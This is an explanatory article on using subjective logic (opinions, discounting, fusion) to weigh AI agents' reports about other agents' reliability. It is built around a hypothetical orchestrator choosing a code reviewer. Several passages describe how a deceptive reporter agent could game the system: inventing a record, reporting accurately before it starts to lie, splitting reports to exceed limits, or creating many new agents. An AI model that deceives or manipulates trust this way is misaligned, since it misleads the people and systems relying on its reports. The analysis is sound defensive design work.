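# Subjective logic for weighing AI agents' reports about each other's reliability

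## How an agent's record becomes an opinion with uncertainty

Subjective logic is a method of reasoning with probabilities when there may be little evidence behind them. It replaces the single number of an ordinary probability with a small set of numbers, called an opinion, that also records how much evidence the estimate rests on, and it provides rules for calculating with opinions. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist later at the University of Oslo, had the idea in 1996 as a doctoral student. He recalls in the preface to *Subjective Logic* (2016) that he needed a formal representation of trust and could not find an adequate one in the literature. Trust between parties that pass recommendations to each other is still one of the method's main uses, and AI agents that vouch for one another raise the same problem.

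In a hypothetical example, an orchestrator O is an AI agent that divides a software project into tasks and assigns them to other agents. O needs someone to review code and must decide whether to use agent X, which it has never used. Agent B has used X for 18 reviews and reports that all 18 were correct. O has checked eight of B's past reports about other agents, and all eight were accurate.

O needs B's report because it has no record of its own on X. It could build one by sending X trial work, but every trial requires a review and an independent way to check it, such as a test suite or a human engineer's time. B has already done this 18 times. Jøsang (2007) notes in *Trust and Reputation Systems* that personal experience usually carries more weight than second-hand referrals, but a party without any experience often has only referrals to rely on.

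### Functional trust, referral trust and the decision to rely

O's problem involves two kinds of trust. Functional trust is trust that an agent will do a given kind of task correctly, here that X will review code well. Referral trust is trust that an agent's reports about other agents are accurate, here that B can tell a good reviewer from a bad one and will report what it found. Jøsang illustrates the difference with Alice, who asks her friend Bob to recommend a car mechanic. Bob needs to be able to judge mechanics and give his honest view, but he doesn't need to be able to repair a car himself.

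If B were an excellent code reviewer, O would have a reason to send B code, but only weak evidence that B judges other reviewers well. Similarly, X's 18 good reviews would not qualify X to vouch for another agent. The scope of the trust must also match. In Jøsang's example, Alice may trust Bob to look after her child while Bob trusts Eric to fix his car, but nothing follows about whether Alice should trust Eric with either job. The eight reports that O confirmed should therefore have been about code reviewers or something close to them. Eight accurate reports about translation agents would perhaps be evidence of B's honesty, but hardly evidence that B can tell when a reviewer has missed a bug.

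Believing that X is reliable is also different from relying on it. Jøsang separates "reliability trust", an estimate of how probable it is that the other party will perform, from "decision trust", the willingness to depend on that party in a particular situation. He imagines a fire drill in which people must climb down from a third-floor window on an old, worn rope. Most would refuse. In a real fire the same people would probably use the rope, and they would be right to. Their estimate of its strength would be the same, but staying inside would now be more dangerous than climbing down.

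Suppose O gains G from a correct review and loses L from a faulty one. If X reviews correctly with probability p, O gains on average by relying on X when p·G is greater than (1 − p)·L. At p = 0.95, O can accept a loss of up to 19 times the gain, but at p = 0.9 only 9 times. With the same estimate of p, O could therefore justify using X to review an internal script but not code that moves money. Even this rule may be too permissive. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, whom Jøsang cites, argue that some damage is so great that an agent should refuse the risk however small its probability and however large the potential gain.

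The economist Oliver Williamson went further in 1993, arguing that the word "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of economic interactions if reliability, utility and risk already explain the decision. Jøsang answers that economic models of risk do not explain how to collect reports about strangers, process them and pass them on, and that trust systems are valuable because they do. Williamson's view is easy to accept for software agents, because "trust", "belief" and "opinion" can all stand for numbers that O's program stores, without implying anything about what O feels or understands. The practical question is whether those numbers predict X's work.

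### From belief functions to subjective logic

The numbers derive from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Ordinary probability requires a reasoner to divide all its confidence among the possible outcomes. If the outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect", any confidence not given to one must go to the other. Dempster–Shafer theory lets a reasoner assign some of its confidence, called belief mass, to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members. Mass on the set {correct, incorrect} commits the reasoner to neither outcome, so the theory can distinguish "I don't know" from "fifty-fifty".

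Jøsang turned this into a calculus for recommendations. His slides for a 1999 security symposium, *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*, represent an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and apply it to chains of certificates in which one authority vouches for another's cryptographic keys. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (Jøsang, 2001) gave a fuller account, which added a fourth number, now called the base rate, and connected opinions to statistical evidence. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) turned the statistical half of that work into a simple scoring engine for online markets. Jøsang's 2016 book made the notation of these and many later papers consistent and corrected some of the earlier operators.

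In his foreword to *Subjective Logic*, Lance Kaplan places himself among the Bayesians, who hold that ordinary probability is enough for all such reasoning. He writes that he knows of no statistical verification of belief theories, which their proponents usually defend with anecdotal examples. He was attracted to subjective logic by its principled link between beliefs and a standard family of probability distributions. That link, which turns B's 18 observations into an opinion, is the best-founded part of the system.

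### The opinion

An opinion concerns one proposition, such as "X will carry out a given code review correctly". It consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, written (b, d, u, a):

- b, belief, is the mass in support of the proposition.
- d, disbelief, is the mass against it.
- u, uncertainty, is the mass committed to neither side.
- a, the base rate, is the probability of the proposition before any evidence about this particular agent.

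Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always satisfy b + d + u = 1. The proposition itself is either true or false, and only the evidence about it is vague. Fuzzy logic, by contrast, handles propositions that are true to a degree, such as "X is a good reviewer". Each opinion also has an owner. B's and O's opinions about X may differ without either party having made an error, because they rest on different evidence.

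For a decision O usually needs one probability, and the opinion yields it by sharing out the uncommitted mass according to the base rate:

P = b + a·u

*Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) calls P the projected probability, which the 2001 paper calls the probability expectation. The name "projected" comes from a triangle with uncertainty at the top corner, disbelief at the bottom left and belief at the bottom right. Every combination of b, d and u is a point in this triangle, and the bottom edge is a probability scale from 0 to 1. A line connects the top corner to the base rate on that edge, and a parallel line through the opinion's point meets the edge at P. In an example from *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013), a draft that preceded the 2016 book, the opinion (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6) projects to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38.

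The vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1, a) is at the top corner of the triangle. It is based on no evidence and projects to the base rate. O has this opinion about X before B's report arrives. Opinions on the bottom edge have u = 0 and are equivalent to ordinary probabilities. Jøsang calls them dogmatic because only an infinite amount of evidence could justify such an opinion about the real world.

### From counts to an opinion

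B starts with a tally of r successes and s failures, here r = 18 and s = 0, rather than with belief masses. (What should count as a success for an AI agent is a separate and harder question.) The Beta distribution, a family of curves that describe uncertainty about an unknown probability, connects the tally to the opinion. Jøsang's 2001 derivation is as follows.

Assume that X has some fixed but unknown probability p of getting a review right, and that each review is an independent trial. A Beta distribution with parameters α and β gives each candidate value of p a density proportional to

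p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1)

By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the density by p and so adds 1 to α. Each failure multiplies it by 1 − p and so adds 1 to β. Jøsang sets the starting values, before any observation, at α = 2a and β = 2(1 − a). After r successes and s failures, then,

α = r + 2a and β = s + 2(1 − a)

The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β), which here equals (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2). The next step is to require that the opinion project to this same mean:

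b + a·u = r/(r + s + 2) + a · 2/(r + s + 2)

Belief and uncertainty should depend only on the evidence, so the equation has to hold whatever the base rate. It can do so only if the terms containing a match each other and the remaining terms match as well. Since the three masses sum to 1, disbelief then follows by subtraction:

b = r/(r + s + 2) for belief, d = s/(r + s + 2) for disbelief, and u = 2/(r + s + 2) for uncertainty

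Jøsang derives the same formulas from a slightly different condition, which is that b must grow with favourable evidence, d must grow with unfavourable evidence, and u must shrink as either accumulates. When u is above zero, anyone who receives an opinion can recover the amounts of favourable and unfavourable evidence behind it, using r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u.

For B's experience of X, r + s + 2 = 20, so b = 18/20 = 0.9, d = 0 and u = 2/20 = 0.1. With a base rate of 0.5, P = 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. O can treat its experience of B the same way, with "B's report is accurate" as the proposition and checked reports as the trials. All eight checked reports were confirmed, so b = 8/10 = 0.8, d = 0, u = 0.2 and P = 0.9. The opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1) expresses B's functional trust in X, and (0.8, 0, 0.2) expresses O's referral trust in B. An operation called discounting determines how O should weaken B's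 opinion of X according to O's trust in B. If other agents had also reported on X, O would also need a rule for fusing the reports.

The beta reputation system is a simpler method that uses the same statistics. Jøsang and Ismail fix the base rate at one half, so that α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, and score an agent by the mean, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.8. For display, they rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, which turns it into (r − s)/(r + s + 2) and puts an unknown agent at zero. A partly satisfactory transaction can add 0.5 to both r and s, and a more valuable transaction can carry more weight. A central server adds up the feedback from everyone who has dealt with the agent and can give less weight to feedback from agents with poor reputations.

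The system can also give old evidence less weight. Each time new feedback arrives, the server multiplies the existing totals by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Jøsang and Ismail include this factor because an agent may change its behaviour over time. However, forgetting also limits how high a reputation can go. With λ = 0.9, an unbroken run of successes cannot push r above 10, so the score cannot exceed 11/12 (about 0.92) and the uncertainty cannot fall below 2/12 (about 0.17). At λ = 0, only the latest transaction counts, and the best possible rating on the scale from −1 to 1 is one third.

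### The constant 2 and the base rate

The 2 in the denominators is a chosen value that acts as two imaginary observations every agent starts with. The base rate divides them into 2a successes and 2(1 − a) failures. With a = 0.5, the starting distribution has α = β = 1 and is flat, so every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Jøsang gives this as the reason for using 2 in his 2013 draft, where he calls the general term W the "non-informative prior weight". A larger W would make opinions slow to respond to evidence, and Jøsang rejects values above 2 for that reason in his 2016 slides.

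The choice of W affects the results while evidence is scarce. If W were 10, B's 18 successes would give u = 10/28, about 0.36, and P would drop from 0.95 to about 0.82. If W were 1, u would be about 0.05 and P about 0.97. An uncertainty of 0.1 therefore measures how much evidence there is compared with two notional observations, not a ten per cent chance of some event. Two systems can compare their values of u only if they use the same W.

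The base rate supplies the whole of P for an agent with no record, and its influence shrinks in proportion to u as evidence accumulates. The default is one divided by the number of possible outcomes, or 0.5 for a yes-or-no proposition. Jøsang uses a medical example to show that this default can be badly wrong. A doctor who knows nothing about a new patient has a vacuous opinion on whether the patient carries a certain infection. With a base rate of 0.5, that opinion would project to an even chance of infection, which is absurd for most diseases. The doctor should instead use the rate in the population until test results come in.

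O could do likewise if it had statistics on code-review agents in general. If such agents got six reviews in ten right, the projected probability for an untried agent would be 0.6, and B's opinion of X would project to 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.96. If they got only two in ten right, the same record would project to 0.92. After eighteen observations the base rate has only a tenth of the total weight, so even a large error in it shifts the result by a few hundredths. After three observations it would still have two fifths. The base rate also depends on which agents O regards as comparable, which neither the Beta distribution nor the opinion determines. The starting distribution is flat only when the base rate a is 0.5. At a = 0.9 its parameters are 1.8 and 0.2, and the density is concentrated near p = 1, so an operator who sets a high base rate is assuming that many agents of the type are close to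 flawless.

### What a single score hides

Records that produce the same score show most clearly why every estimate should include u. The table applies the formulas above with a = 0.5. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the Beta distribution, a conventional measure of the spread of plausible values of p.

| Successes–failures | b | d | u | P | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
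| 0–0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 7–1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 8–0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 18–0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 89–9 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 49–49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

An agent with 8 successes and no failures and an agent with 89 successes and 9 failures both score 0.9. Publishing only the score hides a large difference in risk. Under the Beta distribution, the chance that the agent's true success rate is below 0.8 is about 13 per cent for the 8–0 record and about 0.3 per cent for the 89–9 record. Subjective logic preserves that difference by assigning the records uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.02. The beta reputation system also holds this information in its totals r and s, but loses it when it reduces them to a rating. A designer who prefers the simpler model can keep most of the benefit by publishing the counts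 alongside the score.

It is less clear what O should do with the difference. Jøsang proposes ranking opinions by projected probability and breaking ties in favor of lower uncertainty, which would put the 89–9 agent ahead. In support, he cites an experiment described by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, although each has a projected probability of one third. In Jøsang's terms, the opinion about red has no uncertainty and the opinion about black has an uncertainty of two thirds, so preferring the known risk is no longer paradoxical.

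The experiment shows how people choose, which is not quite the same as how an orchestrator should choose. For a single important review, O has reason to prefer the agent whose reliability it can estimate closely. If O expects to commission hundreds of reviews, giving the 8–0 agent some early work may be worth more, because that agent could turn out to be nearly perfect and O can drop it if it isn't. O needs to know u to follow either policy.

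### What uncertainty does not measure

The uncertainty u = 2/(r + s + 2) depends only on the number of observations, so every new observation lowers it, whatever the outcome and however B obtained it. Halving u takes roughly twice as many observations. B would need 38 reviews in total to lower u from 0.1 to 0.05, and 198 to reach 0.01.

An opinion can have low uncertainty and still give no clear answer. The last row of the table has the same u as the row above it, but its agent fails half the time, which makes it useless as a reviewer and hard to predict on any given occasion. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, distinguish vacuity, which is lack of evidence, from dissonance, which is conflict within the evidence. u measures only vacuity. In their extreme example, (0.5, 0.5, 0, a), u is zero but there is still no basis for a decision. They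 define a separate measure of dissonance, which for a yes-or-no proposition with evidence on both sides equals twice the smaller of b and d. It is 0.98 for the 49–49 record and 0.18 for the 89–9 record.

The formula also doesn't account for how relevant past reviews are to the new task. B's 18 reviews might all have concerned short Python scripts, while O needs a review of concurrent code in C. The derivation assumed the same p for every review, but X's success rate on the scripts may have little to do with its success rate on O's task. If someone replaces the model behind X, the old p may no longer apply at all. A forgetting factor would eventually raise u again, but at a rate fixed in advance, whether or not X had changed.

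The assumption of independent trials can also fail unnoticed. Suppose the 18 reviews covered only six pieces of code, which B submitted three times each, and X gave the same verdict every time. B would have about as much evidence as six reviews provide, which would justify u = 2/8 = 0.25 and P = 0.875. A program that counts submissions would still report u = 0.1 and P = 0.95. Jøsang and Ismail explicitly require independence for combining feedback, and they also assume that the system has authenticated every agent and that no agent can change its identity. They leave it to other mechanisms to meet these conditions.

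The uncertainty u is least able to capture honesty. B could send O the same opinion, (0.9, 0, 0.1), whether it had checked 18 reviews or none. The low uncertainty in that opinion describes the evidence B claims to have. O's only protection in this example is its own record of B, which consists of eight reports that O checked itself. That record has u = 0.2, so it is thinner than the one B claims to have for X.

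## Discounting a report by trust in the agent that made it

Discounting combines O's referral trust in B, (0.8, 0, 0.2), with B's report on X, (0.9, 0, 0.1), to give O an opinion about X. The rule in Jøsang's 2001 paper is still the usual one, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives it as subjective logic's discounting operator. Other rules differ mainly in what O should conclude when it distrusts the reporter.

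### The 2001 rule

Write (b₁, d₁, u₁) for O's trust in B and (b₂, d₂, u₂) for B's report. The discounted opinion is

b = b₁·b₂, d = b₁·d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁·u₂

O's belief in B multiplies both the belief and the disbelief in the report, and everything left over becomes uncertainty. In the example:

- belief is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief is 0.8 × 0 = 0
- uncertainty is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

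O's opinion of X is therefore (0.72, 0, 0.28), which projects to 0.86 with a base rate of 0.5. Converting back to evidence gives r = 2 × 0.72/0.28, or about 5.1, so B's report of 18 successful reviews gives O about as much confidence as observing five itself. At P = 0.86, O can accept a loss from an incorrect review of up to about six times the gain from a correct one, compared with 19 times if it trusted B's report fully.

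The rule depends on what it means for O to distrust B. O's trust is an opinion about whether B, in Jøsang's words, "is knowledgeable and will tell the truth". Jøsang assumes that if this proposition is false, B doesn't know whether X is reliable, so B's report gives O no evidence for or against X's reliability. He concedes that other interpretations are possible, since discounting isn't a physical process that a formula has to match. His interpretation makes the rule equivalent to one in Shafer's theory of evidence that multiplies every specific belief mass by the same factor and moves the remainder to "don't know".

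Jøsang illustrates discounting with a judge who hears the same testimony, (0.9, 0, 0.1), from three witnesses. The judge trusts the first, with opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1), and derives (0.81, 0, 0.19) from that testimony. She distrusts the second, with opinion (0, 0.9, 0.1), and derives the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1), so that testimony has no effect. She knows almost nothing about the third, with opinion (0.1, 0, 0.9), and derives (0.09, 0, 0.91).

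The definition takes the discounted opinion's base rate from the report, which is unsafe. A reporter that O does not trust at all could send (0, 0, 1, 0.99), and O would then hold a vacuous opinion with a projected probability of 0.99. O should instead use its own base rate, which is 0.5 in all calculations here unless stated otherwise.

### Two other views of a bad reporter

In 2006, Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, compared the 2001 rule with two alternatives. The probability-based rule, which they call "base rate sensitive", multiplies by the projected probability of O's trust, P₁ = b₁ + a₁·u₁, instead of by belief alone:

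b = P₁·b₂, d = P₁·d₂, u = 1 − P₁·(b₂ + d₂)

O's trust in B projects to 0.9, so the result is (0.81, 0, 0.19). That opinion projects to 0.905 and contains about 8.5 units of evidence, compared with 5.1 under the 2001 rule. The difference comes entirely from the uncertain part of O's trust. Under the 2001 rule, O acts as if B would be useless in every case that B's record leaves open, whereas under the probability-based rule O assumes that B would be accurate in a share of those cases equal to the base rate.

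The opposite-belief rule treats a distrusted reporter as a liar that says the reverse of what it believes:

b = b₁·b₂ + d₁·d₂, d = b₁·d₂ + d₁·b₂, u = u₁ + (b₁ + d₁)·u₂

Suppose O had checked 18 reports from another agent and refuted 16 of them. Its trust in that agent would be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If the agent now reports (0.9, 0, 0.1) about X, O's disbelief in the agent turns the praise into disbelief in X, giving (0.09, 0.72, 0.19). The 2001 rule would give (0.09, 0, 0.91), which is close to having no opinion.

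The table applies each rule to the same favourable report, (0.9, 0, 0.1), from four kinds of reporter.

| O's record of the reporter | O's trust | 2001 rule | Probability-based rule | Opposite-belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 confirmed, 0 refuted | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.72, 0, 0.28) | (0.81, 0, 0.19) | (0.72, 0, 0.28) |
| No record | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.45, 0, 0.55) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 49 confirmed, 49 refuted | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | (0.44, 0, 0.56) | (0.45, 0, 0.55) | (0.44, 0.44, 0.12) |
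| 2 confirmed, 16 refuted | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.09, 0, 0.91) | (0.14, 0, 0.86) | (0.09, 0.72, 0.19) |

The 2001 rule fits a reporter that is either well informed or has nothing to offer, but it works less well for one that guesses. Suppose an agent labels reviewers "good" or "bad" by tossing a coin, and half of all reviewers are good. About half its reports will be right, as in the third row, although they contain no information. The 2001 rule still raises O's estimate for X from 0.5 to about 0.72, because it counts every lucky guess as evidence of knowledge. The probability-based rule has the same flaw. The opposite-belief rule correctly leaves the estimate at 0.5, but the low uncertainty it assigns is misleading because O has learned nothing.

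The opposite-belief rule fails when a bad reporter is careless or makes things up, rather than consistently reporting the opposite of the truth. An agent that sends arbitrary scores will sometimes praise a good reviewer, and O would then count the praise against that reviewer. The rule also lets a known liar damage a competitor by recommending it. Jøsang and colleagues say that the rule should apply only where the situation makes reversal plausible. They summarise it as "your enemy's enemy is your friend" and doubt that it makes sense over more than two steps.

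To choose between these rules, O would need to know how B behaves when it is wrong, and a count of confirmed and refuted reports does not record that. O could keep more detailed records. If they showed that B's errors are mostly unjustified praise, for example, O could discount B's praise heavily and its criticism lightly. None of the three formulas allows this, because each applies the same trust opinion to favourable and unfavourable reports.

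### The most that one report can contribute

The 2001 rule limits how far any single report can move O, however much evidence the reporter says it has. Let p now stand for the number of B's reports that O has confirmed and n for the number it has refuted. O's belief in B is then

b₁ = p/(p + n + 2)

The most extreme favourable report B can send is (1, 0, 0), which claims unlimited evidence. Discounting turns it into (b₁, 0, 1 − b₁). The evidence in that opinion is

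r = 2·b₁/(1 − b₁) = 2p/(n + 2)

With eight confirmed reports and none refuted, the ceiling is 16/2 = 8 units of favourable evidence, which corresponds to the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2). B alone can therefore never raise O's estimate of X above 0.9. By symmetry, B can also pass on at most 8 units of unfavourable evidence.

B gains little by exaggerating a record that is already long. If O has recorded p successes and no failures for B, and B reports r successes and no failures for X, the evidence that survives discounting is p·r/(p + r + 2), which is always less than p. With p = 8 and 18 reported reviews, this is 8 × 18/28, the 5.1 units found above. If B claimed 100 reviews, O would obtain 7.3 units, and if it claimed 1,000, 7.9. B gains much more by inventing a record. If it has never used X but reports 1,000 successes, O obtains the same 7.9 units, all of them false. The upper limit of p restricts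 the damage from such a report but doesn't help O detect it, and an agent can raise its own limit by reporting accurately for a while before it starts to lie.

Refuted reports lower the ceiling quickly. Two refutations would halve B's ceiling from 8 units to 4. In the long run, the ceiling depends on the reporter's error rate. A reporter that is right nine times in ten has a ceiling of 15 units after 100 checks and 17.6 after 1,000, and it can never exceed 18. If a decision needs more than 18 units, O must get evidence from other sources as well.

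The probability-based rule has a higher ceiling. With a base rate of 0.5, the ceiling is 2(p + 1)/(n + 1), which is 18 units for B and 2 units for a reporter with no record.

All these limits apply to one report at a time. Suppose B sent its 18 reviews as 18 separate reports, and O discounted each one before adding up the results. Under the 2001 rule, each report would contribute 8/11 of a unit, for a total of 13.1. That is more than double what the same reviews contribute in a single report, and well above the ceiling of 8. To enforce the ceiling, O therefore has to recognise which messages come from B and combine everything B has said about X before discounting it.

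### A reporter with no record

Suppose the report came from a stranger, S, instead of B. O's trust in S is vacuous, (0, 0, 1), so b₁ is zero and the 2001 rule gives the report no weight. O's opinion of X stays at (0, 0, 1), as it would if S had said nothing or if O knew S to be a liar.

Jøsang and colleagues give an example in which this seems too strict. A traveller arrives in a town known for its honest citizens and asks the first person he meets to recommend a car mechanic. The person says that David is cheap but sometimes does poor work, while Eric costs a bit more and always does a perfect job. The traveller knows nothing about this person's record but has good reason to believe the advice. Under the 2001 rule, he would remain completely ignorant about which mechanic is better. Under the probability-based rule, the town's reputation sets the base rate of his trust, so it affects how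 much weight he gives the advice.

With a base rate of 0.5 for strangers, the same rule turns S's report of (0.9, 0, 0.1) into (0.45, 0, 0.55). O's estimate for X rises from 0.5 to 0.725 because of a report from an agent O knows nothing about. The discounted opinion contains only about 1.6 units of evidence, so O's own trial work would soon outweigh it. The honest town's high base rate is more dangerous. If the traveller's trust is (0, 0, 1, 0.99) and a citizen reports (1, 0, 0), claiming certainty, the discounted opinion is (0.99, 0, 0.01). That is equivalent to 198 observations, from one conversation with a stranger. Jøsang and colleagues find this result counterintuitive and suggest using the probability-based rule only for the last link in a chain of recommendations. They call the 2001 rule "safe and conservative".

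An orchestrator can justify a high base rate for first-time reporters only if it has checked reports from many of them in the same setting and found most accurate. Even then, the rate would describe past first-time reporters, and giving weight to new ones gives people a reason to create more agents. Someone who can do this easily can send the orchestrator many reports from new agents, each adding a little evidence.

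Newcomers can still gain influence under the 2001 rule, because O can check a report without relying on it. If O confirms one report from S, its trust in S becomes (0.33, 0, 0.67). A later report from S of 18 successful reviews would contribute about 0.9 of a unit of evidence. But O has to do the checking before it gets any benefit from S, and the extra evidence may not be worth the effort if O already has reporters with good records.

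### Tests against known reliability

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015) began one of the few systematic tests of discounting, *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, by setting out what they thought a good rule should do. If a reporter is certain that a proposition is true, the receiver's opinion of the proposition should equal its opinion of the reporter. If the reporter is completely uncertain, the receiver should be too. The receiver's belief in the proposition should never exceed its belief in the reporter. The 2001 rule meets the last two requirements but not the first, because it converts disbelief in the reporter into uncertainty about the proposition.

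They proposed four rules that meet all three requirements. One is a simple formula that an anonymous referee suggested. The other three treat opinions as points in the triangle of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and project the report into the part where belief does not exceed the receiver's belief in the reporter. These three differ in how much of that area they use.

The experiment simulated networks of 50 agents. Each agent had a fixed, randomly chosen probability of answering truthfully, which only the experimenters knew. The probability of a direct link from one agent to another ranged from 5 to 25 per cent. Agents first asked their direct contacts between 2 and 29 questions with known answers, and formed opinions from the counts of true and false replies. A randomly chosen explorer then had to estimate the truthfulness of all the agents it had never questioned, using reports from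 those it had questioned. An agent that lied about another sent a random opinion. The experimenters generated ten networks for each link probability and explored each network 25 times.

They measured error as the difference between the projected probability and the agent's true probability of answering truthfully. They also measured it as the geometric distance between the explorer's opinion and the ideal opinion, which has the true probability as its belief and no uncertainty. The table gives median errors for each new rule and for Jøsang's rules in the matching set of runs.

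| New rule | Probability error: new / Jøsang | Geometric error: new / Jøsang |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, widest area | 0.141 / 0.144 | 0.415 / 0.585 |
| Referee's formula | 0.156 / 0.155 | 0.454 / 0.608 |
| Geometric, second version | 0.143 / 0.142 | 0.457 / 0.584 |
| Geometric, third version | 0.163 / 0.145 | 0.607 / 0.593 |

Cerutti and colleagues report that the best new rule outperformed Jøsang's by about 5 per cent on probability and 56 per cent on geometric distance. Those figures come from a statistical test that ranks paired differences, and are not reductions in error. The median errors fell by about 2 per cent and 29 per cent. Every difference was statistically significant, but a difference of 0.003 in an estimated probability would rarely change a decision.

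The larger gain on geometric distance probably doesn't come entirely from better judgement about agents. The ideal opinion has zero uncertainty, so this measure penalises any uncertainty a method expresses, justified or not, and the 2001 rule expresses a lot by design. A direct test of whether that uncertainty was justified would group the explorer's opinions by uncertainty and check whether the more uncertain estimates were further from the truth.

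The experiment also paired each new discounting rule with a new fusion rule, a weighted average, but paired the 2001 rule with Jøsang's method of adding evidence, so either change could account for the results. It did not test the probability-based or opposite-belief rules. It gave each agent a single probability of telling the truth, whether the agent was answering a test question or reporting on another agent, so functional and referral trust were the same. Agents lied at random, never strategically, which suited the 2001 rule's assumption that a bad report contains no information.

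A strategic liar could exploit a weakness in the best-scoring rule that random lies would seldom expose. Cerutti and colleagues point out that the referee's formula turns a report of certain disbelief, (0, 1, 0), into certain disbelief for the receiver, however little the receiver trusts the reporter. Their best geometric rule, as defined, does the same. A single hostile message from a stranger could therefore disqualify X if O had no other reports. Under the 2001 rule, the same message would have no effect. This is a strong reason for an orchestrator that accepts messages from unknown agents to prefer the 2001 rule, despite its slightly lower score.

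### Does discounting have a sound basis?

Discounting has no derivation comparable to the one that turns counts into opinions. *Subjective Logic and Other Challenges*, a set of university lecture slides, shows how much the result can vary with the method. In its example, you hold the opinion (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) about John, who holds the opinion (0.7, 0.05, 0.25) about Sally. The 2001 rule gives a projected probability of about 0.60 for Sally. If you first split each opinion's uncertainty between belief and disbelief in proportion to their sizes, and then multiply, the projected probability is 0.76. If you split the uncertainty equally, it is 0.68. One difficulty the slides list is that nobody knows what John's errors imply about Sally.

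Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that discounting does not handle evidence sensibly. Fusing opinions as independent adds up their evidence. Discounting passes on a fraction of B's evidence about X, but that fraction depends on how much evidence B reports, whereas one would expect it to depend only on O's trust in B. If O's trust rests on eight confirmed reports, discounting keeps two thirds of B's evidence when B reports two reviews, but only 29 per cent when B reports 18.

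The problem shows in the formula p·r/(p + r + 2), which gives the same result when p and r are exchanged. O would derive the same 5.1 units if it had checked 18 of B's reports and B had tested X only eight times. Škorić and colleagues argue that one cannot tell whether the resulting evidence comes from O's record of B or from B's record of X. When B's record of X is very large, the result depends only on O's record of B. They put the surviving evidence at about p/4 because of an algebraic slip. The correct limit is p, which matches the ceiling derived above.

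Škorić and colleagues also show that the result depends on whether opinions are discounted or combined first, when it shouldn't. In their example, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday, forming the opinions (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Alice's trust in him is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If Bob combines his results before reporting them, Alice's opinion has an uncertainty of 0.449. If she discounts each day's result and then combines them, the uncertainty is 0.345, although she has received the same information. The same flaw let B exceed the ceiling by splitting its report. They propose fixing it by scaling the evidence itself, a method that becomes important in networks of recommendations.

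A related criticism comes from Bayesian analysis of recommendations. *On Beta Models with Trust Chains* (Muller and Schweitzer, 2013) formally analyses what happens when a Beta model admits statements by third parties, and identifies the family of models that remain valid. A simple case shows why the extension is difficult. Suppose B's report is genuine with probability t and otherwise unrelated to X, and that its content gives no clue as to which. If the report is genuine, O should adopt B's distribution for X's success rate, which is concentrated near 1. Otherwise, O should keep its flat starting distribution. O's correct distribution is therefore a mixture of the two, with weights t and 1 − t. Such a mixture is not a Beta distribution, so no combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty can represent it exactly.

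The same calculation is also the best defence of discounting. With t = 0.9, the mean of the mixture is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, which is the projected probability under the probability-based rule. With t = 0.8, it is 0.86, which is the result of the 2001 rule. Both rules therefore give the right average for a reporter that is either genuine or irrelevant. They differ only in whether O estimates the chance of a genuine report by its projected trust in B or, more cautiously, by its belief alone. If O needs one probability for one decision, it loses nothing by using a simple formula, provided this description of the reporter is right. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope defend the rules more modestly. They regard how trust is passed on as a psychological and social phenomenon with no objectively correct formula, call for more experiments, and allow that different situations may need different rules.

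The approximation is much worse for the risk that X is a bad reviewer. Under the mixture with t = 0.8, X has about a 10 per cent chance of getting fewer than half its reviews right, nearly all because B's report might be worthless. Under the Beta distribution for the discounted opinion (0.72, 0, 0.28), that chance is only 1.4 per cent. The difference matters if O intends to give X hundreds of reviews, because a worthless report would affect all of them. O can avoid the error by storing B's report separately from its own trust in B and combining them only when it needs a probability.

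## Fusing reports from several agents

B's report leaves O with the opinion (0.72, 0, 0.28) about X. No report from B alone could raise O's estimate above 0.9, so O needs a report from another agent to go higher. Suppose agent C has also used X for 18 reviews of its own and reports that all were correct. O has confirmed eight of C's past reports and refuted none, so discounting C's report gives O a second opinion of (0.72, 0, 0.28). Fusion combines the two opinions into one. Subjective logic has several fusion operators, and the right choice depends mostly on how the reporters obtained their evidence.

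### Cumulative fusion

If B and C watched X do different reviews, O can simply add up the evidence. Jøsang imagines a single observer who has seen everything that both reporters saw. That observer's favourable evidence is r₁ + r₂ and the unfavourable evidence is s₁ + s₂. Write (b₁, d₁, u₁) and (b₂, d₂, u₂) for the two opinions about X after discounting. Converting them to evidence, adding, and converting back gives

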